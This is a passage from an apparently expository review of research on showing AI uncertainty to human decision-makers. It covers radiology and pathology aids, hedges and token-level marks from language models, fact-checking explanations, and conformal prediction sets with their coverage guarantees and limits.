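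Average accuracy was 75.0% without help, 75.3% with the heatmap and 77.8% when the prediction and its certainty were added. All four radiologists said that the certainty affected their trust in the prediction, and they reported changing their minds at a certainty of 70% to 80% if the heatmap also looked plausible. The study doesn't show whether the certainty improved accuracy, because it gives a single result for the prediction and the certainty together, and the gain might have come from the prediction alone. The radiologists had also already seen the heatmap, which may have changed how they interpreted the certainty. An experiment could separate these effects by giving some radiologists the prediction without the certainty and varying whether the heatmap is shown first.

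The gain is also small compared with the radiologists' own inconsistency. Agreement between each radiologist's two unaided readings was only fair to moderate (kappa 0.31 to 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When they changed an answer because of the heatmap alone, the change was wrong 55% of the time.

### Trust in an uncertainty map

The spinal tuberculosis study appears to give stronger support for showing uncertainty. Duan and colleagues had nine physicians each review 30 of the system's outlines, half with the coloured uncertainty map and half without. With the map, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose most among the residents, the least experienced group.

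Neither result shows that physicians got better at finding the system's mistakes, because the study did not measure that. The researchers timed the physicians and had them rate the quality of each outline and their trust in it. They did not ask the physicians to correct the outlines, and they did not score whether the physicians accepted good ones and rejected bad ones. The study reports that the map's uncertainty alerts flagged the erroneous region in 80% of obvious failures, but it is unknown whether any physician noticed the errors.

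The map did help distinguish good outlines from poor ones. In the third of test cases with the lowest uncertainty, 2.1% of pixels were wrong, compared with 18.4% in the third with the highest. A physician who used the map well would trust the outlines in the low group more and those in the high group less. The researchers chose ten good, ten middling and ten poor outlines, so they could have checked for this. But they report trust only as an average over all outlines and by seniority, and that average could equally have risen because physicians trusted the poor outlines more. Reviews may have been shorter because physicians went straight to the doubtful areas, or because they saw a reassuring map and stopped looking.

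## Uncertainty put into words by language models

A system that identifies pills picks one item from a fixed catalogue, so a single number can express how uncertain its whole answer is. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write sentences, and one reply to a medical question may combine a correct diagnosis with a doubtful dose and an invented reference. The reply itself can include a hedge before the answer ("I'm not sure, but...") or a reason for the doubt. The interface can also mark the doubtful words or steps.

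### Hedges before the answer

Language models sometimes hedge without being told to, because the text they learned from is full of hedges. Developers can also ask for hedges in a prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) includes a prompt for the model to answer in one sentence and, if it is uncertain, to show this by "precisely hedging this answer". Developers can instead measure the model's uncertainty separately and have software insert a hedge whenever it passes a threshold. They can also train the model further. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a training method by Eikema and colleagues that made a model's hedges match its confidence better.

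Like a low confidence score, a hedge is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In recent models it does, but the difference is small. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

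Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time. If following a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, a person with no other information should therefore reject hedged answers and accept unhedged ones. If following a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times as bad, they should reject every answer, hedged or not.

The larger problem is that three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Given one wrong and one right answer picked at random, someone using only the wording would identify the wrong one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When a question lacked the key detail, the models asked for clarification about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed which person or thing was meant, and 52% of those answers were wrong. They hedged these wrong answers about as often as wrong answers to complete questions (27% against 22%, a difference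 that could be due to chance).

When models do choose between different hedges, more confident wording tends to go with higher accuracy. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports accuracy by wording for two models that used the same question-answering method.

| Wording | Correct, Qwen | Correct, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| No hedge word | 58.7% | 61.1% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
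| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |

These differences are large enough that a reader who knew them could use them. But Qwen used none of these expressions in 67% of its answers (Llama in 29%), and these plain answers were right only about 60% of the time, so a reader who takes a plain answer as a sign of confidence will misjudge many of them.

A model can also use the same hedge with different levels of confidence in different tasks. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had each model answer a question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the first. If two in ten did, the model's confidence in the first answer counted as 80%. They then averaged this confidence over every sentence that contained "I think"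 to measure the confidence behind that phrase.

On new questions from the same dataset, these averages were off by about 11 percentage points for GPT-5. On questions from other datasets they were off by 26 points, so a phrase that stood for 70% confidence in one task might stand for 45% in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at 8 and 12 points. Models mostly kept their expressions in the same order of confidence across tasks, but for several models this was largely because unhedged sentences stayed at the top. For one Qwen model, the average correlation between the rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. They also measured confidence by how consistently a model answers, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time counts as fully confident.

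Readers react strongly to small changes in wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". They relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time, although most speakers would use these two phrases interchangeably. So a model that picks between them more or less at random will change what people do for no good reason.

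### What people do with a hedge

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on hedges, *I'm Not Sure, But*. Their 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and chosen them so that half were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Participants could follow the links in the answers or search the web.

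| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The nine-point rise in accuracy with first-person hedges means that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Half of the answers were wrong, so relying on the AI less across the board would have lost as many correct decisions as it gained. Kim and colleagues attribute the rise to lower overreliance.

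This is surprising, because the researchers had assigned the hedges at random, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. Participants must have found that out some other way, most likely by checking. In the first-person group, they reported using their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They were also about as accurate on unhedged answers (74%) as on hedged ones (76%), so the hedges may have made them more careful with all of the system's answers, not just the hedged ones.

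The people without AI did at least as well and took less time. The hedges undid most of the damage from a system that was no better than chance, which is much easier than improving on a good one. With a system that was right 95% of the time, the same hedges would lead people to check many correct answers.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact words matter, because only the first-person hedges had significant effects on overall agreement and accuracy. The evidence for this is weak. When they compared first-person and impersonal hedges directly, they found no significant difference on either measure. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of unhedged ones, a wider gap than the first-person hedges produced (73% against 80%).

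*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) varied where the AI's hedges appeared. The experiment used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI which piece to place and cannot see the result. The 210 participants read the exchange up to one of the AI's replies and said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or give a more specific instruction. The AI, GPT-4.1, had picked the right piece in only 36% of these moves.

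| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 |
| Message plus a description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 |
| Description plus hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 |
| Description plus hedges set by the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 |

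With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. When the researchers used their knowledge of the correct piece to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, participants did about as well as people who could see the board. This shows that people can use hedges that are in the right place, although no real system could place them this way, because a system that knew which of its moves were wrong would not make them.

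Poelitz and colleagues also tested a version that a developer could build. They asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge whenever its answers were spread widely enough over the pieces. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Of the hedged moves, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so the hedges were hardly better than random. Acceptance of the 13 right moves fell from 87% to 49%. People did significantly worse than with the perfectly placed hedges. They also seemed to do worse than with the description alone, though that difference could be due to chance.

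The plain description of the piece cut the acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 points, with no loss on right moves. Adding perfect hedges to the description cut the acceptance of wrong moves by about another 21 points. The description expressed no doubt, but it let people compare what the AI had done with what they had asked for.

Participants in this experiment judged recordings, and their choices had no consequences. The 36% success rate also makes rejecting moves unusually attractive. Still, the hedges that models write on their own separate right from wrong answers about as weakly as the ones Poelitz and colleagues generated, so the realistic condition is probably the better guide to what users get today. Without help, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 each hedged in fewer than 1% of turns in this game and asked for clarification in 3.5% to 16.7%.

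### Marks on the doubtful parts

A reader can't tell from a hedge at the start of a long answer which part to check. Marks on single words or steps could show this, and the model's own calculations can supply them with little extra computation. A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The interface can colour each word by how improbable it was. If the model wrote a word in three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 90% and 90%, their geometric mean, the usual average for such figures, is 74%, so the word's uncertainty is 26%.

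The probability a language model assigns to a word measures doubt about the wording, not about the facts. A model that could equally well have written "often" or "usually" will show high uncertainty at that word, even though the choice doesn't matter. It may also assign a 99% probability to an incorrect dose. Kim and colleagues similarly note that the probability of a whole output may not be what users mean by uncertainty.

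Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared marks at three levels of detail. They assigned 192 people to four groups of 48 and had each person answer eight hard medical questions with the help of answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Half of the answers were wrong. All groups read the same answers and could click on links or search the web, but the display of uncertainty differed:

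- One group saw a red bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. The researchers got this *output-level* figure by asking the model for it.
- A second group saw *relation-level* marks. The model had split its answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it and given each an uncertainty, which the researchers then adjusted with a published method. Participants saw the result as a diagram of linked boxes.
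- A third group saw *token-level* marks, with uncertain words shaded red. They could set how uncertain a word had to be before the shading appeared.
- The last group saw no uncertainty.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | 4.25 |
| Output-level | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | 4.09 |
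| Relation-level | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | 3.96 |
| Token-level | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | 4.16 |

The token-level marks were meant to warn people but made them less cautious. People who saw the marks agreed with about six more right answers and six more wrong answers in every hundred than people who didn't, and their overall agreement was significantly higher. Perhaps a few red words make the rest of the page look safe, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

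The other two displays did not significantly change agreement, but they made people less sure of their final answers, by 0.16 points for the output-level figure and 0.29 points for the relation-level diagram. The output-level group had the lowest d′, but Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference between displays in how much better people did with right answers than with wrong ones. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

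The clearest effect of the relation-level diagram was that people checked less. Those who saw it clicked on links in 32% of cases, against 56% without any display, and searched the web in 25% of cases, against 34%. They searched more often when the model was wrong (34%) than when it was right (16%), so they directed some of their checking to the answers that needed it. Villavicencio and colleagues reasonably worry that the diagram draws people away from independent checking. But the people who saw it followed wrong answers no more often than the group with no display, so checking less seems to have done little harm in this experiment. Checking may not have helped much with these questions. One participant who reported careful web searches was very confident and got half of them right.

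The study can't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because one group saw a bar, one a diagram and one coloured text, and the numbers behind them came from different methods. The researchers defend this as realistic, since each level of detail needs its own method in practice. They did not select answers for which the uncertainty was accurate, and they suspect the model's figures were overconfident. Better-placed marks might therefore have a larger effect, as better-placed hedges did in the puzzle game.

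### Written reasons for doubt

A confidence score of 60% doesn't show people what to check, but an explanation that two of the model's sources disagree about the date of a study lets them look up the date. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method for writing such explanations. It takes a claim and two or more pieces of evidence and works in four steps.

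1. **Measure the uncertainty.** The model gives a probability to each of three verdicts: that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. The method computes the entropy of these probabilities, which is highest when all three are equal. Probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% have an entropy of 1.16, and the maximum is 1.58.
2. **Find connected passages.** As a language model reads, it calculates how much weight each word should give to every other word, which researchers call *attention*. The method takes the part of the model's last layer whose attention matters most to the verdict and looks for groups of words in two texts that give each other a lot of weight. Neighbouring words in a group form a passage, and each pair of passages gets a score for the strength of the connection.
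3. **Label each pair.** A second language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, reads the claim and the evidence and decides whether the passages in each pair agree, disagree or are unrelated.
4. **Write the explanation.** The first model receives the three highest-scoring pairs, together with three worked examples. It states its verdict and then describes how the agreements and conflicts affect its certainty. In one variant, the researchers also reduce the attention that parts of the model pay to all other words while it writes.

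The output might state that a phrase in the first document contradicts the claim, making the model more certain that the claim is false, while a phrase in the second document agrees with the claim, making the model less certain.

Sun (2026), in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes whether an explanation is faithful to what the model did, seems plausible to readers, or is useful to them. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the others.

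To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input and measured how much the model's uncertainty changed. Faithful explanations should mention the inserted word more often when its effect is larger. When the researchers asked models to explain their uncertainty without the connected passages, the correlation between a word's effect and how often explanations mentioned it was negative for all three models on both datasets (−0.03 to −0.13), so explanations were slightly less likely to mention the words that mattered more. With the new method the correlations were positive, but the highest was only 0.10, so the size of the effect accounted for at most about 1% of the variation in whether explanations mentioned the word. These explanations also left out more than half of the passage pairs the method supplied.

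Twelve people judged plausibility by ranking three explanations of each claim, one from a plain prompt and one from each of the two variants of the new method. They ranked one of the new method's explanations first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. Because two of the three explanations came from the new method, random rankings would have put one of them first 67% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence for the consistent preference that Sun and colleagues report, and it doesn't show whether people could use the explanations to spot a wrong verdict.

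### The fact-checking experiment

*Show me the evidence* examined how useful the explanations were to people. Warren, Sun and colleagues gave 208 participants eight claims each from professional fact-checking sites. For every claim, participants saw an AI verdict of true or false and the AI's certainty as a percentage. One group also read an uncertainty explanation written with the method above. Another read a *verdict explanation*, which gave reasons why the claim was true or false, and the third read only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. The verdict was wrong for four of the eight claims, and the certainty was below 50% for half of them. The researchers edited the explanations by hand to give them the same structure and similar lengths.

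Participants could open two documents with the evidence in the same window with one click. In an early trial, people read these closely and ignored the AI, because they could decide whether the claim was true without it. The researchers therefore asked participants to choose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research" instead of judging the claim themselves, with a limit of five minutes per claim.

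| Explanation | Used right advice | Used wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |
| Verdict explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Neither | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |

People who read the uncertainty explanations used both wrong and right advice less often than the other groups, so their lower use of wrong advice doesn't by itself show that the explanations helped. The three values of d′ are nearly identical, so at most the explanations slightly changed how often people used advice overall, with reasons to doubt lowering it and reasons to believe raising it. Even that change could be due to chance, because the type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the advice, and this did not depend on whether the advice was right.

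The certainty percentage mattered more. People used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when the certainty was high and 47% of the time when it was low. The gap was 21 points among people who saw only the percentage and 12 points among those who also read why the AI was uncertain. The difference between these gaps was not significant, and it does not support the idea that reasons make people more responsive to the AI's uncertainty.

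The percentage was easy to mistake for the probability that the verdict was right. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build, and the AI judged it false with 31% certainty, which makes the verdict sound probably wrong. The researchers derived the 31% from entropy. If a model picks the likelier of two verdicts, it must give that verdict a probability of at least 50%, so 31% can't be that probability. If certainty is one minus the entropy, for example, 31% corresponds to a probability of about 81%.

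The uncertainty explanation for this claim also wrongly listed the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as evidence that agreed with the claim. The words came from a sentence denying that a professor had said this. Some participants called explanations of this type contradictory and confused, while others used the stated sources of doubt to judge when to trust the system less.

Access to the evidence documents probably explains much of the null result. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, and participants named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. Someone who has read both documents hardly needs a summary of where they conflict. The explanations seem to have replaced some reading: 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% of those with uncertainty explanations and 57%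 of those with verdict explanations. A version of the study without documents would show whether the explanations help people who can't check the evidence.

Choosing "Do more research" is also a milder step than an override. Participants who rejected a correct verdict faced no consequences for asking for more work and did not have to say what the right answer was. This probably made participants more willing to reject advice than a fact-checker with a deadline would be. The comparison between groups is still fair because they all had the same option, but the experiment can't show whether any explanation led to more correct verdicts. With eight claims and about 70 people in each group, it could also have missed a modest effect.

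### Warnings about the system as a whole

Most chatbots show a general notice such as "AI can make mistakes", which is the same for every answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller warning would work better for health questions. They showed 116 people only the standard notice. Another 384 first went through cards that described risks of language models, each with an example conversation. Some cards covered risks specific to health, and some participants also read why the risks arise, for instance because a model generates text from probabilities.

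All 500 participants then read the same five prepared health conversations. Those who had seen the cards rated their trust in language models for health information at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for the others. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones did. Explaining the causes of the risks had no clear effect. People who had seen the cards were no more confident in deciding when to use a language model (3.85 against 3.97 out of 5, a difference that could be due to chance).

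The study measured only attitudes. Participants never had to accept or reject advice, and their confidence ratings don't show how well they would have done so. Among participants who saw only the standard notice, those who understood language models least were the most confident.

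## Sets of possible answers from conformal prediction

If people are only warned that an answer may be wrong, they have to work out the alternatives themselves. A *prediction set* lists the answers that remain possible, such as "eczema, psoriasis or ringworm" instead of "eczema". A longer list means the model is less certain. Developers often build these lists with *conformal prediction*, which Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book. The method turns the probabilities from any existing model into lists that contain the right answer at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%.

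A person given a list has to decide whether the right answer is on it and, if it has several items, which one to pick. Overriding the model means choosing an answer that is not on the list.

### From probabilities to a list

The developer needs a trained model and some *calibration cases*, which are cases with known answers that the model did not see in training.

1. **Score the calibration cases.** The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. If a patient had eczema and the model gave eczema a probability of 0.65, the score is 0.35. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
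2. **Find the threshold.** With n cases and an error rate of α, the developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th smallest score.
3. **Build the list for a new case.** The system computes the same score for every possible answer and keeps those that score no higher than the threshold.

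Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.80. Every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20 then stays on the list.

| Probabilities of four diagnoses | Scores | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | The first diagnosis |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.22, 0.08 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.78, 0.92 | The first three diagnoses |

Adding the unknown score of the new patient's true diagnosis to the 99 calibration scores shows why this works. If the new patient comes from the same population as the others, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the true diagnosis is on the list.

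The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are poorly calibrated. A poor model gets a high threshold and therefore produces long lists. If a model gave every diagnosis the same probability, every list would contain every diagnosis, which would satisfy the guarantee but wouldn't help anyone narrow down the diagnosis.

Another common score adds up the answers' probabilities, from the most probable answer down to the true one. This avoids the empty lists that the simple score can produce when no answer is probable enough.

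### What the guarantee covers

The share of lists that contain the right answer is called *coverage*. The guarantee is that

P(the right answer is on the list) ≥ 1 − α.

This probability is an average over cases, so the chance that a particular patient's list contains the right diagnosis can be higher or lower. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are easy to diagnose and 20 are hard. If the list contains the right diagnosis for 78 of the easy patients and 12 of the hard ones, coverage is 90%. But for a hard patient the chance is only 60%, and a doctor who assumed 90% would trust the list too much. Similarly, a disease that affects one patient in 100 could be missing from the list of every patient who has it, and coverage could still be 99%.

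Even specialists describe the guarantee loosely. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets an example list containing B and D as "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise applied papers that call the method's uncertainty "personalized", because nobody can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data. Developers can guarantee coverage separately for groups, such as patients with each diagnosis, but every group needs its own calibration cases.

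### Small calibration samples in medicine

The guarantee also averages over the random choice of calibration cases. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that this makes the guarantee much less useful to hospitals than it sounds. The 90% is the average a hospital would get if it kept recalibrating with fresh cases. In practice, a hospital will probably calibrate once and use the same threshold for many patients, so an unlucky sample affects all of them.

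They demonstrated this with a model that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into nine types. They calibrated it many times with different small samples, aiming for 90% coverage, and measured each threshold's coverage on other images. Coverage fell below 85% in 19% of the calibrations that used ten cases and in none of those that used 200.

The 19% is close to the theoretical value. With ten cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% if all ten scores are among the lowest 85% of patients' scores, which has a probability of 0.85^10, or about 20%. With the 99 cases in the worked example, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points, so a hospital aiming for 90% would usually get between 84% and 96%.

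A 1% error rate requires at least 99 calibration cases. With fewer, every list has to include every possible answer. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a 2026 paper on a prototype for lung cancer treatment, says the guarantee "holds at any sample size". That is true on average across calibrations, but a doctor could easily take it to mean that a small sample is good enough. Kladny and colleagues note that a stricter guarantee exists for a single calibration, but that it is of little use unless the sample is very large.

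### New scanners and rare tissue

The ranking argument fails if new cases differ from the calibration cases. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues tested this on prostate biopsies in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022). Their model labelled each biopsy as benign or cancerous, and they set the error rate at 0.1%. The system flagged a biopsy for a pathologist when the list contained both labels.

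| Biopsies | Errors, model alone | Errors with prediction sets | Flagged for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 794 from the same laboratory and scanners | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| 179 with rare types of tissue | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

The sets prevented most of the errors on rare tissue, but sent four in five of those biopsies to a pathologist. That seems reasonable, since a pathologist ought to see these cases. But the error rate was still about 17 times the chosen 0.1%. The system gave a single label to only 36 of the rare biopsies, and three of those labels were wrong. A pathologist who had learned from ordinary biopsies that a single label is almost never wrong would have trusted these labels far too much. Of the 108 benign samples that can look like cancer, the system flagged 106 and called the other two cancer.

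The 0.1% error rate was also more of a setting than a guarantee. The standard formula requires at least 999 calibration cases for each label at that rate, but the researchers had only 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer.

When the slides came from a scanner that was not used in training, the error rate exceeded the chosen rate at every setting. Olsson and colleagues detected this with a statistical test that compares the model's predictions on new slides with those on the calibration slides. The test needed 49 slides to detect a new scanner and only 10 to 12 when the laboratory was also different. A hospital could therefore run the test on a small number of slides before it starts using such a system. The test works on batches, though, so it can't identify which slide a pathologist should doubt.

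When there are only two possible labels, a prediction set also suggests no new alternatives, because a pathologist shown "benign or cancer" will already have considered both. Conformal prediction is then mainly a principled way to choose the cut-offs at which a confidence score should trigger a review.

More recent work on cervical smears raises doubts about larger sets. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) had four experts label the same 438 images and compared their labels with the sets from three conformal methods, each applied to three models. The sets often included labels that no expert had chosen, which the usual coverage tests do not penalise. The sets were also better at reflecting ambiguous images than at detecting images unlike the training data. This is expected, because the sets are built on the model's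 probabilities, which can be misleadingly high for unfamiliar images and so produce a small set without the right answer.

Neither study tested whether the sets helped clinicians. The experts in both supplied labels, and nobody made a diagnosis while looking at a prediction set. Olsson and colleagues estimated how well their system would work together with a pathologist, but they assumed expert-level accuracy on the flagged biopsies.

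### Conformal sets against lists of three

The best evidence on how people use prediction sets comes from online participants. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial, meaning the researchers published their plan before collecting the data. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and one of three kinds of help, with 50 people in each combination.

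In one task, people saw a photograph of a household object for 0.22 seconds and picked its name from 20 options. In another, they read a Reddit comment and picked the emotion it expressed from ten options. In the third, they read a sentence from Wikipedia and picked what kind of thing a highlighted name referred to, such as a politician or a sports team, from 20 options. Some people had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. Those who saw the model's answers could still choose any other option. Everyone did 20 practice cases and saw the right answer after every case, in both practice and the test.

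The comparison with lists of three is useful because those lists also offer alternatives, but their fixed length means they don't show how uncertain the model is. The researchers set the error rate of the conformal sets to match that of the lists, so that both would contain the right answer about equally often.

| Task | Model's top answer correct | Average length of conformal set | Accuracy gain over no help (d) | Accuracy gain over lists of three (d) |
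|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The effect size d is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread between people. It is not the d′ of signal detection theory. On the emotions task, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time and people with lists of three 55.4% of the time, a gap of 3.7 points, or a d of 0.4. All six gains in the table are statistically significant. People with lists of three were also more accurate than people with no help on emotions (d = 0.8) and names (d = 0.6), but their gain on objects (d = 0.3) could be due to chance.

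The sets did not reliably save time. People with conformal sets were faster than both other groups on the names task, with a d of 0.9 in each comparison. There were no significant differences on the other two tasks, though people without help were the fastest on average on the emotions task.

Varying the length of the sets seems to help mainly because many of them contain a single answer, and accuracy rose most on those cases. In a follow-up, Cresswell and colleagues tested 50 new people on the emotions task with sets that were slightly longer (2.77 items on average) but had the same target error rate. Fewer of these sets had only one item, and accuracy fell to 56.9%, which removed more than half of the advantage over lists of three.

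### Choosing from the list and leaving it

These results show that conformal sets helped people more than lists of three did, but not that people became better at noticing when the model was wrong. On the emotions task, about 92% of the sets contained the right answer, and people chose from the set 92% of the time. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying length may better communicate when to trust them. But the matching percentages aren't evidence that people could tell which sets to trust, because people could have rejected only sets that contained the right answer.

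People were wrong in about 41 of every 100 emotion cases. In at most 8 of these, they chose an answer outside the set, and in at most another 8, they chose from a set that did not contain the right answer. In the remaining 25 or more, which is most of the mistakes, the right answer was in the set but people picked a different item from it. The guarantee does not prevent this kind of mistake. The model's ranking and probabilities could have helped people choose, but the researchers deliberately withheld them.

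Some results for individual objects suggest that people also followed bad sets. On objects that the model often misidentified, including bandages, batteries and buckets, people with conformal sets tended to do worse than people with no help. The sets tended to help with objects that the model recognised better than people did. Both results would be expected if people followed the model more often in general. This analysis was not preregistered, so it should count for less than the main results.

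The trial also lacked the most useful comparison, a single answer with a confidence score. A one-item set looks the same as an ordinary recommendation, so the gains on those cases might have come from showing a confident answer rather than from using sets. On the emotions and names tasks, the model's top answer was right more often than people with conformal sets were. Always accepting that answer on the emotions task would have scored 67%, eight points more than people with sets did. But on the objects task, all three groups beat the model, including the people without help.

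An earlier experiment by Babbar and colleagues compared single answers with sets. Cresswell and colleagues object that its designers picked the images by hand, partly to highlight cases where the single answer was wrong.

No experts took part in the trial, and the tasks needed only general knowledge and fluent English. Participants who trusted a long list as much as a short one were following the instructions, because the screen worded the guarantee as a probability for the case at hand ("There is a 92% probability the answer is one of"), the misreading that Hullman and colleagues warn about.

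### Systems that forbid other answers

If people are poor at judging when to choose an answer outside the prediction set, a designer can require them to choose from it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested such a system in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 online participants, who sorted 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bear, oven and truck. In the strict version, participants could choose only from the set. The lenient version added an "Other" button that let them pick any category.

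People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model's top answer was right 84.8% of the time. The strict version gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every error rate worth using, so the freedom to override the list hurt these participants' accuracy more than it helped.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this result with two counts from the lenient version. People seldom found the right answer when it was missing from the set, and they more often gave a wrong answer when the right one was there. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the same finding to justify restricting people's choices. These counts are weaker evidence than the direct comparison of accuracy, because the second includes people who picked a wrong item from within the set, which a strict system doesn't prevent.

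The developer of a strict system has to choose an error rate. Lowering the rate means the lists exclude the right answer less often, but it also makes them longer, which leaves more of the work to the person. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez search for the best rate by testing different ones on people. They assume that someone who picks the right answer from a list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it. Any list without the right answer would have led to a mistake. A single response therefore shows how the person would have done at many other error rates, so the search needs far fewer responses. Their data support the assumption on average, since people were more accurate with shorter lists except on easy images, but no experiment can confirm it for an individual person.

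### When the right answer is not on the list

In a strict system, a person who knows the right answer can't give it if it isn't on the model's list. With a 10% error rate, this guarantees a wrong decision in about one case in ten, however skilled the person is.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, measure *counterfactual harm* by counting cases in which a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Under the assumption about shorter lists, this harm is the share of cases in which the person's unaided answer is right but not on the list. If lists exclude the right answer in 5 of 100 cases and the person would have chosen it alone in 3 of them, the harm is 3%.

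A developer can therefore estimate the harm before anyone uses the system, from people's unaided answers to calibration cases. To keep it below a chosen limit, the developer picks a threshold at which

(harmed cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

With 199 calibration cases, the threshold is allowed to harm at most 9 of them under a 5% limit and at most one under a 1% limit.

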